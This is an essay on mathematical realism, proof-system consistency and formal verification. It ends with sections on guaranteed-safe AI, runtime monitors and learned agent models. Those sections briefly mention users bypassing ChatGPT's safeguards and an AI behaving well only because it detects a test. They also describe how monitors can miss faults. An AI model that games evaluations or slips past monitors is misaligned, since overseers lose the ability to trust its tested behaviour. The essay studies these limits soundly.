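Penelope Maddy once relied on the indispensability argument, but she later objected that scientists don't treat a theory's success as confirming all its parts. Her main example, which she recalls in *On the question of realism* (Maddy, 2020), is the atom. Atoms were indispensable to the best available scientific theory well before Jean Perrin's experiments in the early twentieth century, but she argues that they were not fully confirmed until after those experiments.

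Scientists also use assumptions that they know to be false. They treat water as infinitely deep when they analyse waves, and matter as continuous when they analyse flowing liquids. Similarly, the robot's model represents distance as a real number with endless decimals. The engineer used real numbers because they made the proof easy. A year without collisions would not convince her that the corridor contains infinitely many points. Maddy concluded that mathematics may be among the parts of a theory that scientists use without believing.

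Her other objection concerns new axioms. Some questions about sets can't be settled from the standard axioms, and set theorists argue about which axioms to add. They argue on mathematical grounds, whereas holism implies that they should follow the latest physics. Designers of proof assistants also choose axioms without consulting accident statistics for robots.

In *Indispensability and Naturalism*, Anderson (2001) reports Mark Colyvan's reply that Maddy relies on an unsatisfactory idea of naturalism. If philosophy is continuous with science, a philosopher may tell scientists that their evidence supports more than they think. The philosopher Brown argues that scientists' attitudes to atoms changed in a more complicated way than either Quine or Maddy supposed.

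Holists have a better reply about the false assumptions, because physicists know how to remove them. A more accurate theory, which gives the exact formula for waves in water of limited depth, explains why assuming infinite depth works. The infinite-depth formula overstates wave speed by only about 0.2% when the water is half a wavelength deep. Nobody has a comparable theory that removes numbers from all of physics and explains why using them worked. As for new axioms, holists can say that physics supports them indirectly, by supporting the mathematics that physicists use and that the axioms help to prove.

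Many philosophers now defend a narrower argument, that we should believe in mathematical objects where they help to explain something. North American periodical cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years, and some biologists think these prime-numbered cycles protect them from predators. A predator with a four-year cycle would coincide with a 12-year cicada every 12 years, but with a 13-year cicada only every 52. Critics doubt that the number theory itself explains anything here. The same doubt applies to the robot, since one could attribute its safety to the brakes and the floor and treat the formula as a way of describing them.

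### How much mathematics applications need

Even if practical success supports mathematics, it may support only a small part of it. Feferman (1993), in *Why a Little Bit Goes a Long Way*, asked which parts of mathematics, if any, science justifies. Feferman (1997), in *Scientifically applicable mathematics in weak systems*, conjectured that a system called W is enough for all or almost all the mathematics that scientists apply. W can describe real numbers and many kinds of functions, but it is a conservative extension of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, which means that any statement about whole numbers that W proves already follows from those axioms.

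He supported the conjecture by working through standard textbooks on functional analysis, the branch of mathematics behind quantum mechanics. His notes covered bounded operators, a large class of the operators that represent physical quantities, but he had done only preliminary work on unbounded ones, which include position and momentum. He also discussed two controversial proposed models in physics that seemed to need more than W. The applied mathematician George Papanicolaou told him he could not think of a compelling physical situation that required such things.

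Verification may be a harder case than physics. Rabin's decidability theorem states that a mechanical procedure can settle every statement of a certain kind about an infinite branching tree. Computer scientists use it to justify some methods for checking or constructing programs that react to their surroundings. According to *How unprovable is Rabin's decidability theorem?* (2015), the theorem probably can't be proved without axioms asserting the existence of very abstract and complicated sets. W has no such axioms. Büchi's theorem, a similar result about a single infinite sequence of moments, underlies much model checking and seems to need much weaker axioms. *The logical strength of Büchi's decidability theorem* (2016) notes, however, that the usual proofs use a restricted form of Ramsey's theorem about infinite sets.

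This is a possible exception to Feferman's conjecture, but it hardly affects an engineer verifying one robot. The strong axioms are needed to prove that the procedure works for every statement about the infinite tree, but checking a small finite model against one formula usually takes only elementary reasoning about a list of states.

A holist can accept all of Feferman's results and point out that they still leave some mathematics in place. If W is indispensable, practical success supports W. She can add that removing strong axioms doesn't show they are dispensable, since the theory without them may be awkward to use, and Feferman agreed that strong assumptions can have practical value. However, her claim now covers much less mathematics than engineers' general-purpose provers rely on.

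### Choosing a framework without believing it

Rudolf Carnap thought the dispute misunderstood what frameworks are for. In 1950 he distinguished questions asked inside a framework from questions about the framework itself. "Is there a prime number greater than 100?" is an internal question, and arithmetic answers it. Carnap took "Are there really numbers?" to be a practical question about whether to talk in terms of numbers at all, although it sounds like a deeper question of the same sort. He thought people should decide it by how simple, fruitful and convenient the framework is, and that being convenient does not make a framework true.

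This fits many choices in verification. Suppose the engineer wants to require that, wherever the robot is, some route back to the depot remains open. Linear temporal logic can't express this because it describes one course of events at a time. Branching-time logic can, because it has an operator for "there is a possible future in which". She uses branching-time logic for this job and goes back to linear temporal logic for the next. It would be strange to treat these choices as evidence about whether time branches, since she changes logics to suit the job.

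Quine replied that scientists choose ordinary theories for the same kinds of reasons, such as simplicity and fruitfulness, so he saw no sharp line between adopting a framework and believing a theory. Gödel pointed out a gap in Carnap's account when he criticised the idea that mathematics is a matter of convention. A convention must not imply anything false about the world, but an inconsistent framework implies everything, including both that the robot stops and that it doesn't. The framework must therefore be consistent, and people can't make it consistent by choosing to adopt it.

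### Comparing logics like scientific theories

Anti-exceptionalists hold that logic has no special method of its own. In their view, people should compare logics as they compare scientific theories, by fit with the data, simplicity and explanatory power. The data are mostly arguments that people confidently judge to be good or bad, together with mathematical practice and the paradoxes.

Supporters of this method reach opposite conclusions with it. Timothy Williamson defends classical logic, partly because it is simple and strong and has served mathematics well. Graham Priest thinks the sentence "this sentence is false" is both true and false, and prefers a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. If a door is listed as open in one maintenance record and shut in another, classical logic allows an engineer to infer anything from the two records, including that the robot's top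 speed is 50 m/s, while Priest's logic doesn't. But most engineers would correct the records, and even one who preferred Priest's logic for handling contradictory records would need a further argument that some contradictions are true.

Working robots are poor evidence for choosing between logics. For example, intuitionists reject the general law that every statement is either true or false, mainly because of statements about infinite collections. The proof about the robot's speed cap splits into the cases p > 2 and p ≤ 2, and intuitionists accept that split because a processor can always compare two 32-bit numbers. Intuitionists and classical logicians therefore predict the same behaviour from the robot, so its success favours neither logic.

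Anti-exceptionalism also faces a circularity problem, because people need some logic to work out what a logic implies about the data. Sometimes both sides of a dispute over logic accept every step of that reasoning, as in the speed-cap proof. When they don't, each side may conclude that its own logic is better supported.

### Do formal methods improve software?

If usefulness is a reason to choose a framework, somebody has to measure it. Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton tried to do so in 1997 with CDIS, an information system for air-traffic controllers in London that contained nearly 200,000 lines of code. Its developer, the British company Praxis, had specified the system formally but used formal methods to design only some parts, so Pfleeger and Hatton could compare those parts with the rest of the same project.

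Records from before delivery gave no compelling evidence that the formally designed parts were better. After delivery, the system as a whole had about 0.8 reported faults per thousand lines, which was low compared with published results for other software. Pfleeger and Hatton suggested that formal specification had led to simple components that were easy to test thoroughly, but they could not separate the effect of the formal methods from that of the testing. The developers had also used different methods for different kinds of component, so some parts may have been harder to write than others. Because the developers had done little proof, the study is better evidence about formal specification than about verification.

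A few later studies allow stronger comparisons, although each has an obvious weakness. In 2002 Ann Sobel and Michael Clarkson compared lift-scheduling programs written by student teams. Every program from the teams trained in formal methods passed the standard tests, while fewer than half of the others did. Daniel Berry and Walter Tichy objected that the trained students had volunteered for the training, so they may have been more able or motivated to begin with.

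In HACMS, an American military research programme, hired attackers took control of a small uncrewed quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt its software with formal methods, and the attackers failed to take control of it again, even with six weeks and access to the source code. The rebuilding also improved the software's overall design, so the result can't show how much the proofs contributed.

The tests of CompCert by Yang and colleagues are probably the best comparison of software built with and without formal methods, because every compiler translated the same random programs. But CompCert optimizes programs less aggressively than the best-known competing compilers, which leaves fewer opportunities for error. No one has randomly assigned a large number of similar industrial projects to use or not use formal methods.

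The evidence so far supports using formal methods where mistakes have serious consequences, but it has very little bearing on whether the axioms are true. Students who write better lift programs after a course in logic may have learned to state requirements carefully, which they could also have learned from a logic that turned out to contain a contradiction.

### What a relative consistency proof gives

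Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a prover like Lean cannot prove the consistency of its own type theory if that theory is consistent. Such a proof would not reassure anyone who had doubts anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

Logicians can instead prove that one system is consistent if another is. Mario Carneiro did this for Lean's type theory, using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, with extra axioms for inaccessible cardinals. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes too large to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones. His proof translates each type into a set. In Lean, a proof of a statement is an element of a type, and a false statement corresponds to the empty type. If Lean's rules allowed a proof of a false statement, the translation would produce an element of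 the empty set, which is a contradiction in set theory.

Another result runs in the opposite direction, so the two systems are equiconsistent, meaning that either both are consistent or neither is. In *inductive types = set theory?* (Huỳnh, Carneiro and Lee, 2021), an online discussion among Lean users, Carneiro explained that it therefore makes no sense to doubt one system more than the other. When a newcomer asked why he hadn't simply proved Lean consistent, he replied that a consistency proof always raises the question of what it assumes. Everything people have learned about set theory now counts as evidence about Lean, although the proof doesn't help someone who doubts both.

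Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, warn that equiconsistency is still a weak guarantee. If ZFC is consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" produces no contradiction. Yet the enlarged system proves the false statement that a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC will eventually find one.

Whether a system's consistency is enough to trust its proofs depends on the specification. Suppose a consistent system with basic arithmetic proves that a program never sets a speed above 2 m/s. If the program did so at some step, the same system could prove it by working through the calculation up to that step, and would be inconsistent. So any "never" claim of this kind that a consistent system proves is true. But a consistent system can still prove falsely that a program eventually sends the robot home. Ruling that out requires the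 system's theorems to be true, which consistency alone doesn't guarantee.

Bresolin and Mamino prove that Lean's type theory has the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as set theory with inaccessible cardinals, under the usual translation. Anyone who believes the set theory's theorems on these subjects can therefore believe Lean's too, including those about whether a program eventually finishes.

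Refusing to use the axiom of choice would not weaken Lean's assumptions much. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that, even without choice, a version of Lean's type theory with two universes (levels of types) and the law of excluded middle proves the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without choice. By Gödel's theorem, ZF can't then prove that version of Lean's theory consistent, unless ZF is itself inconsistent. However, a particular proof may need much less than the prover allows. The robot's 3 m theorem, for example, could still be proved without any inaccessible cardinals.

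The guarantee also applies only to the theory that somebody has analysed. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro says his original soundness proof no longer applies directly to Lean 4 because the new version changed some rules for defining types, though work by Ullrich covers part of the difference.

### Girard's paradox

A framework can be shown to fail without any empirical test. In 1971 the logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory in which the type of all types was an element of itself. The rule looked natural and made the theory very flexible, but Jean-Yves Girard soon showed that it leads to a contradiction.

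His argument adapts an old paradox about infinite orderings. A well-ordering is an arrangement in which every non-empty collection of elements has a first member, such as the whole numbers in their usual order. Well-orderings can be arranged by length. With a type of all types, one can collect all well-orderings into a single well-ordering that is longer than every member of the collection. But it is also a member of the collection, so it is longer than itself. In Martin-Löf's theory this contradiction produces an element of the empty type, and so a proof of every statement.

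Martin-Löf had argued that calculations in the theory always finish, which would have implied that the theory was consistent. But his argument relied on much the same principle as the theory itself, so anyone who doubted the type of all types had no reason to accept the argument's assumptions. This is an extreme form of the danger that Carneiro described.

The repair arranged types in levels, so that each universe of types belongs to the next one up and none belongs to itself. Lean uses universes of this kind. No experiment played a part in the discovery or the repair, and no record of successful applications could have saved the original theory. The rule remains useful where people don't need proofs. The main Haskell compiler allows a type of types that belongs to itself, and programmers tolerate this because they use Haskell to write programs, not as a foundation for mathematics.

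### A century without a contradiction

No one has found a contradiction in ZFC, whose main axioms date from 1908 and the early 1920s. How strongly this supports ZFC's consistency depends on how likely people would be to have found a contradiction by now if one existed.

Suppose someone is 90% sure that ZFC is consistent. If she thinks an inconsistent ZFC would have had only a 5% chance of lasting a century undetected, then a century without a known contradiction raises her confidence to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05), or about 99.4%. If she thinks the chance was 90%, her confidence rises only to about 90.9%. These numbers are invented, but the history of inconsistent systems gives some reason to prefer the 5% figure. Gottlob Frege's system lasted nine years before Bertrand Russell found its contradiction in 1902. A system that Quine published in 1940 lasted about two years, and Martin-Löf's lasted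 no longer than that.

But these are all contradictions that people found, and a system with a deeply buried contradiction would still be listed as a success. Most mathematicians also use only a small part of ZFC, and most Lean users need few of its universes. Their work resembles the brake trials on dry floors, because an inconsistency in the more extreme axioms would probably not have shown up in it.

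An engineer can settle for less than full consistency, though. Suppose the prover accepts a 20,000-step proof that the controller never sets a speed above 2 m/s, but the controller, running exactly as its program says, sets 3 m/s at its millionth step. Someone could write out those million steps as a proof that the controller does exceed the limit, and the two proofs together would give a contradiction only a few million steps long. So if the proof system has no contradiction of manageable length, it has no proof of manageable length that the controller never does something it in fact does within a manageable time. A record of use is much better evidence about short contradictions than about long ones.

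This also shows how observation could, in principle, lead someone to a fault in logic. A robot's behaviour might prompt an engineer to write out the steps and find a contradiction. The written contradiction would then be enough to establish the fault, without the robot's behaviour as evidence.

### An agent that approves its successor

Some agents may need to rely on a proof system in a way that people usually don't. An agent might take an action only after proving in a system T that the action is safe. If it considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T, it can't examine every proof the successor will ever find, so it wants to establish in advance that any action T proves safe really is safe. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem is an obstacle to proving this in T.

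Write □P for "T proves P". The formula □P → P then says that if T proves P, P is true. Löb's theorem says that if T proves □P → P, then T already proves P. It follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose that T proves □P → P.
2. Add "P is false" to T. The enlarged system proves that T doesn't prove P.
3. If T doesn't prove P, then adding "P is false" to T can't cause a contradiction, because any contradiction would amount to a proof of P. The enlarged system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
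4. By Gödel's second theorem, the enlarged system is inconsistent.
5. Since adding "P is false" to T causes a contradiction, T proves P.

Let P be "action b is safe". If the agent could prove □P → P for every action b, then by Löb's theorem it could prove that every action is safe, even driving down the stairs. So if T is useful for judging safety, the agent can't prove in T that every action T proves safe is actually safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty for self-modifying agents in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

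The obstacle arises only when the agent must approve proofs that nobody has found yet. If the successor supplies a proof that an action is safe, the agent can check it and reach the same conclusion in T. The agent can also verify a particular successor directly. For example, it can verify a new controller that caps the speed at 2 m/s with a short proof about the controller's code, without trusting T in general.

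An agent can get around this limit by giving its successor a weaker system that T can prove sound. The successor must then give its own successor an even weaker one. An agent that starts with ten such levels can approve ten generations this way. People face the same logical limit, but they trust their proof systems for other reasons, including their long record of use. An agent that will act only on proofs cannot use such reasons.

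### Learned confidence in consistency

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed how a program could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. They treated the probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, so a price of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 80%. Each day the program receives more theorems and adjusts its prices. It is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy and risking only a limited loss can make unlimited profits from its prices.

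Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a program exists, and that it comes to assign high probability to limited statements of its own axioms' consistency. Let f be any computable function, such as f(n) = 2ⁿ. On day n, consider the statement that no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from the axioms. If the axioms are consistent, the inductor's probability for this statement approaches 1 as n grows. With f(n) = 2ⁿ, the statement for day 100 covers proofs of up to about 10³⁰ symbols, far more than anyone could check.

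By Gödel's theorem, the axioms can't prove the unlimited statement that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction, and if they are sound, they can't refute it either. In that case, the inductor's probability for the statement settles strictly between 0 and 1. Its probability for each limited statement can still be close to 1, since only the unlimited statement rules out contradictions of every length.

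The result shows that a program can learn to assign a high probability to consistency without proving it. It doesn't show that any particular axioms are consistent, because the theorem about growing trust assumes consistency. An engineer also can't use it to calculate how confident to be in Lean, because the algorithm in the paper is far too slow to run for this purpose and the theorem doesn't give the number of days before the probability reaches a level such as 0.99. An agent that requires proof still couldn't approve its successor, since even a probability of 0.99 is not a proof.

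## How far can evidence support a model of the agent and its environment?

Even if an agent trusted its proof system completely, its proofs would apply only to a model of itself and its environment. The delivery robot's model needs little more than limits on speed, delay and braking, all of which an engineer can measure. Some researchers want guarantees for far more capable agents, whose models would have to cover power grids, streets or people. These researchers and their critics disagree mainly about whether evidence could ever support such models well enough.

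### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using three components to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system can remain an opaque neural network, provided the verifier can check what the system proposes to do.

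Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in dangerous systems. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, but users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release. A system might also behave well only because it has detected that it is in a test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of models, but bridge engineers relied mostly on calculations, materials tests and safety margins, not on formal proofs.

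The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should overapproximate, allowing everything that could happen and perhaps more. The delivery robot's model already does this for the planner by allowing it to propose any speed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing the same for people, so that the world model contains a set of possible behaviours and the proof must hold for all of them.

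Overapproximation reduces the evidence a model needs, but it also reduces what can be proved from the model. Suppose the robot's model allows a person to run at 3 m/s in any direction. The robot takes up to 2.5 seconds to stop from 2 m/s, and in that time the person could cover 7.5 m while the robot covers 3 m. To be sure of stopping before they meet, the robot would have to keep 10.5 m away from everyone, which would prevent it from moving at all in most corridors. If the model instead assumes that people don't run towards moving robots, the robot can do its job, but that assumption needs evidence about how people behave.

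Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
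| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

The theorem that the delivery robot's controller never sets a speed above 2 m/s is close to level 5, since it holds whatever happens in the corridor, but it doesn't rule out a collision. At level 4, a proof connects the world model to physics, which observation has to support. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells, which people can only learn by examining them. At levels 2 and 3, the support comes from experts, whose models are only as good as the observations behind them.

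### What the critics doubt

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even someone who accepts a proof based on a world model must still be convinced that the model matches the world. He would rather engineers spent their time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but he thinks its advocates claim too much for it.

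He also considers neural networks with billions of parameters far too large to verify directly. Dalrymple and colleagues can mostly accept this, because their verifier may check a network's proposed actions instead of its parameters. The delivery robot's controller does something similar with the planner's speeds. But an action's safety depends on its effects, so checking actions makes the guarantee depend even more on the world model.

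Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines that synthesise DNA should come with safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a piece of DNA is harmless to humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for less: machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Defenders of such proofs say biologists would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. That seems feasible, but the proof wouldn't show that the permitted sequences are harmless, which would rest entirely on the biologists' judgement.

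Other critics point out that nobody has such guarantees for machines in the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. Defenders answer that a model can be accurate without being exact. A prediction that a room will stay below 50 °C may be reliable even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. They add that a monitor can detect departures from the model, and recommend the method for well-understood systems such as electricity grids, not for chatbots.

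One critic complains that advocates of formal verification argue for its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees, but argue for its feasibility by restricting it to closed, well-understood domains. The critic also says that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. That goes too far, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition. The complaint about importance and feasibility is harder to answer, because the agents people most want to constrain are those that talk to people and act on their behalf.

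Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, they say the world model should include uncertainty about itself, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. Second, they argue that an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity only if the world were fairly predictable, so accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might choose. An accurate model might also be too complicated to use in a proof. Third, they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether a proof based on those assumptions is worth the effort.

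Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, has funded projects that may help answer this question. Less than a year after the paper's publication, defenders cited these projects in reply to a critic who had asked for a demonstration.

### Doubt about the model sets the limit

Some elementary probability shows what is at stake. Let F be the event that the agent violates its specification during some period, and H the event that its model holds throughout that period. Then

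P(F) = P(F | H) P(H) + P(F | not H) P(not H).

Neither P(H) nor P(F | not H) can be greater than 1, so

P(F) ≤ P(F | H) + P(not H).

Suppose a proof shows that P(F | H) is at most 10⁻⁹, and the engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model doesn't hold. P(F) is then at most 0.010000001, or about 1%. Improving the proof until P(F | H) is at most 10⁻¹² makes no practical difference to this bound, but halving the chance that the model doesn't hold roughly halves it.

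Hatfield-Dodds's advice is good in a case like this, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the model. The proof may still have been worthwhile. If the software without it would have had a 5% chance of failing even when the model held, the bound would have been 6%.

The actual risk may be much lower than the upper bound, because a departure from the model doesn't always lead to a violation. For example, a slightly slippery floor does no harm when nothing is in the robot's way. If only one departure in a thousand leads to a violation, the risk is about 10⁻⁵. But that fraction has to come from observation or judgement, since the proof doesn't cover cases in which the model fails.

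The 1% could mean that the model fails on one journey in a hundred because of occasional spills, or that there is a 1% chance the engineers have misunderstood how the brakes work, in which case the model is wrong for every robot on every journey. The bound for a single journey is the same in both cases, but a company with 10,000 robots should worry far more about the misunderstanding, because it could make all the robots unsafe at once.

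Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for agents that act in steps. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is provably safe for n steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of being safe in reality. With ε at one in a million and ten steps per second, the bound is about 99% after 17 minutes and about 42% after a day. Defenders therefore suggest verifying an agent for short periods and renewing the approval each time. This helps if somebody checks the model against new observations before each renewal. Otherwise, the risk over the whole day stays the same.

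### Counting clean trials

How much can testing reduce the doubt about a model? Suppose each trial independently has a probability p of revealing a violation. The probability of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

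If n trials produce no violations, they support an upper limit of about 3/n on the violation rate. Three hundred clean trials therefore support a limit of 1%, and a limit of 10⁻⁶ takes about three million. A robot that makes 200 journeys a day would need about 41 years to complete that many, while a fleet of 100 would need 150 days. One machine would have to run for about 340,000 years without a violation to support a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A single violation raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

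Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. However, the 95% upper confidence limit is about three failures per million miles, and a car that failed once every million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that their conclusion holds only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they were used to them, and the earlier miles would then be a poor guide to the failure rate.

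Reducing the doubt about the model to 10⁻⁹ by trials alone would take three billion trials that show no error in the model. Anyone who could run that many realistic trials could count the agent's failures directly and wouldn't need the proof.

Engineers can reduce the number of trials needed, but each way of doing so adds an assumption. One way is to record measurements, which can be more informative than a pass or a fail. If fifty stops show an average deceleration of 2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.1, the required 1 m/s² is ten standard deviations below the average. A stop that weak is almost impossible if decelerations follow a bell curve, but that curve doesn't describe stops on a mopped floor. Another way is to combine parts. If two obstacle sensors fail independently, about 3,000 clean trials of each would support the same failure rate as three million clean trials of the pair.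 But sensors can share a weakness, just as proof checkers can, and both might fail to detect a glass door.

### A robot hands over a table leg

Different kinds of test can also expose unwritten assumptions. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) examines BERT 2, a robot that hands parts to a person assembling a table. The robot holds out a table leg and lets go when its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. The researchers considered two required success rates for handovers, 95% for a factory and 60% for a laboratory.

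They first wrote a probabilistic model of about 300 lines and checked it with PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. They had no measurements, so they assumed that each sensor was right 95% of the time. PRISM calculated a success rate of 99.9995%. The modelled robot waited until all its sensors agreed or 100 seconds had passed, so occasional wrong readings had little effect.

They also built a simulation that ran the robot's real control code. In early runs the robot sometimes dropped the leg, which nobody had considered when writing the model, so the researchers changed the program that judged success to count early drops as failures. Only 80 of 100 simulated handovers then succeeded. The formal model had in effect assumed that the robot never dropped the leg, while the simulation suggested a drop rate of 20%. The real robot then picked up and carried the object 100 times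 and dropped it three times. In a further experiment, ten volunteers attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. Of the 12 failures, seven occurred because the robot didn't register the person's pull, three because it misjudged where the person's hand was, and two because it lost its grip.

| Method | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| Model checking | 99.9995% |
| First simulation | 80 of 100 |
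| Real robot with volunteers | 88 of 100 |
| Revised simulation | 87.8% of 500 |

The model checker's result had satisfied both requirements, but the experiment was strong evidence that the factory requirement was not met. If the true success rate had been 95% and the attempts independent, the probability of 12 or more failures in 100 attempts would have been below 1%. PRISM had calculated correctly, so the proof claim was true, but the model claim was false because the model left out dropped legs and people who pull gently.

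Webster and colleagues revised the simulation with more realistic weights, materials and joint limits. They made its tracking system lose the object in 3.1% of readings, and lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error. They then revised the formal model, and report that its result agreed closely with those of the simulation and the experiment.

The final agreement between the simulation's success rate (87.8%) and the experiment's (88%) is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted the simulation to the failures they saw in the experiment. They acknowledge that it matched the individual failure rates less well. A better test would have been to predict the results for ten new volunteers, preferably people with no experience with robots, since eight of the original ten worked or studied in robotics and all had practised first. The earlier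 disagreement was more useful because it exposed an assumption that was missing from the model. Measuring the robot's grip separately showed that the simulation was wrong about the grip too.

### Checking the model while the robot runs

Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex method collects evidence about a model during operation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains that the method starts from a proof of the form A → [α]P. Here α is the model, written as a program that includes both the controller's choices and the physics. The proof shows that every run of α that starts in a state satisfying A ends in a state satisfying P.

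The monitor takes two measured states, ω and ν, and checks whether some run of α leads from ω to ν. If one does and ω satisfies A, then ν satisfies P. ModelPlex does the difficult reasoning in advance and produces a formula, so the monitor only has to insert the measured values.

Suppose the delivery robot is braking from 2 m/s and the monitor takes a reading every tenth of a second. The model requires a deceleration of at least 1 m/s², so the second reading should be 1.9 m/s or less. On the wet floor the robot slows only to 1.95 m/s. No run of the model goes from 2 m/s to 1.95 m/s in that time, so the monitor raises an alarm.

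The central theorem of *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* is that the system is safe if the monitor's formula is true of the current measurements and control choices. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the formula will be true at the next reading. When the formula is false, the robot may or may not be in danger. The monitor detects a departure from the model as soon as the physical effects appear. The theory shows that a fallback acting at the start of the departure could recover, but only in the model, and on the wet floor the fallback relies on the same weak brakes.

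The theorem also assumes that the measurements are correct. Suppose a badly fitted distance sensor always reads 1 m too high. As the robot approaches a cupboard, the readings shrink at the rate the model predicts, so the monitor approves each step until the robot hits the cupboard. A second sensor might have revealed the error.

Like older safety switches, ModelPlex monitors overrule a controller's bad decisions, but they also check whether the physics matches the model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* stresses that the monitors are themselves proved correct. Their logs are better evidence for the model than a count of journeys without a collision, because each check of the deceleration could have failed even in an empty corridor.

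### Models learned from behaviour

Nobody can yet describe how an assistant built on a large language model chooses its next step the way engineers can describe how brakes work. Koohestani (2025) proposes in *AgentGuard* to learn the model from the agent's behaviour. A program records what the agent does and translates it into moves between states such as "collecting information" and "trying to fix the bug". It uses the frequencies of these moves to build and continually update a Markov decision process. A model checker then calculates, for example, how likely the agent is to succeed or how many more steps it is expected to need, and the system can alert a person if the result passes a limit.

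Koohestani illustrates this with RepairAgent, an agent that repairs software. After forming a hypothesis about a bug, it might search the code 75% of the time and look for similar function calls the other 25%. A high expected number of steps could mean that the agent is repeating itself without making progress and that someone should stop it.

A model built in this way fits the recorded behaviour almost automatically, so the fit is little evidence that the model will predict new behaviour. If the agent has never deleted a database in 50 opportunities, a model that uses the observed frequency will give deletion a probability of zero, but the 3/n rule allows a true rate of up to 6%. Koohestani accepts that runtime verification can't prove anything about paths the agent hasn't taken.

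The choice of states can also mislead. A Markov decision process assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent fixes 50 easy bugs at the first attempt, and fails three times on each of 50 hard ones before giving up. It has succeeded in 50 of 200 attempts, so the learned model gives each attempt a 25% chance of success. The model still predicts 25% after two failures on the same bug, although the agent has never succeeded at that stage. Adding the number of failures to the state would solve this problem, but developers currently define the states by hand, so they would have to see the need for it. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and we don't yet know how often developers would choose well.

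Some researchers now learn the model of the environment from data too. They train a simulator on recordings, usually video, to predict what will happen after each action, then run a robot's control policy in it to see whether the policy is safe. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a simulator needs accreditation before its results can count as evidence. Engineers normally test a policy they don't yet trust in a simulator they have already validated, but a learned simulator is as untested as the policy.

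The main danger is actions that are rare in the recordings. Careful human drivers brake early, so their recordings contain few examples of braking late. A policy that brakes late puts the simulator in situations it has little data on, and the resulting video may still look entirely convincing. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes a related point about causes. A system can learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without being able to predict what would happen to a particular car if its visibility got worse.

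Oefinger and colleagues set out five levels that a simulator should pass in order. At L0, its videos look realistic. At L1, different actions lead to suitably different results. At L2, its developers have declared the conditions and time span within which its reactions are valid, and it returns no results outside them. At L3, there is a way to tell whether a failure came from the simulator or from the policy. At L4, success in the simulator predicts success in reality within the declared conditions, and the results count as evidence of safety only at this level.

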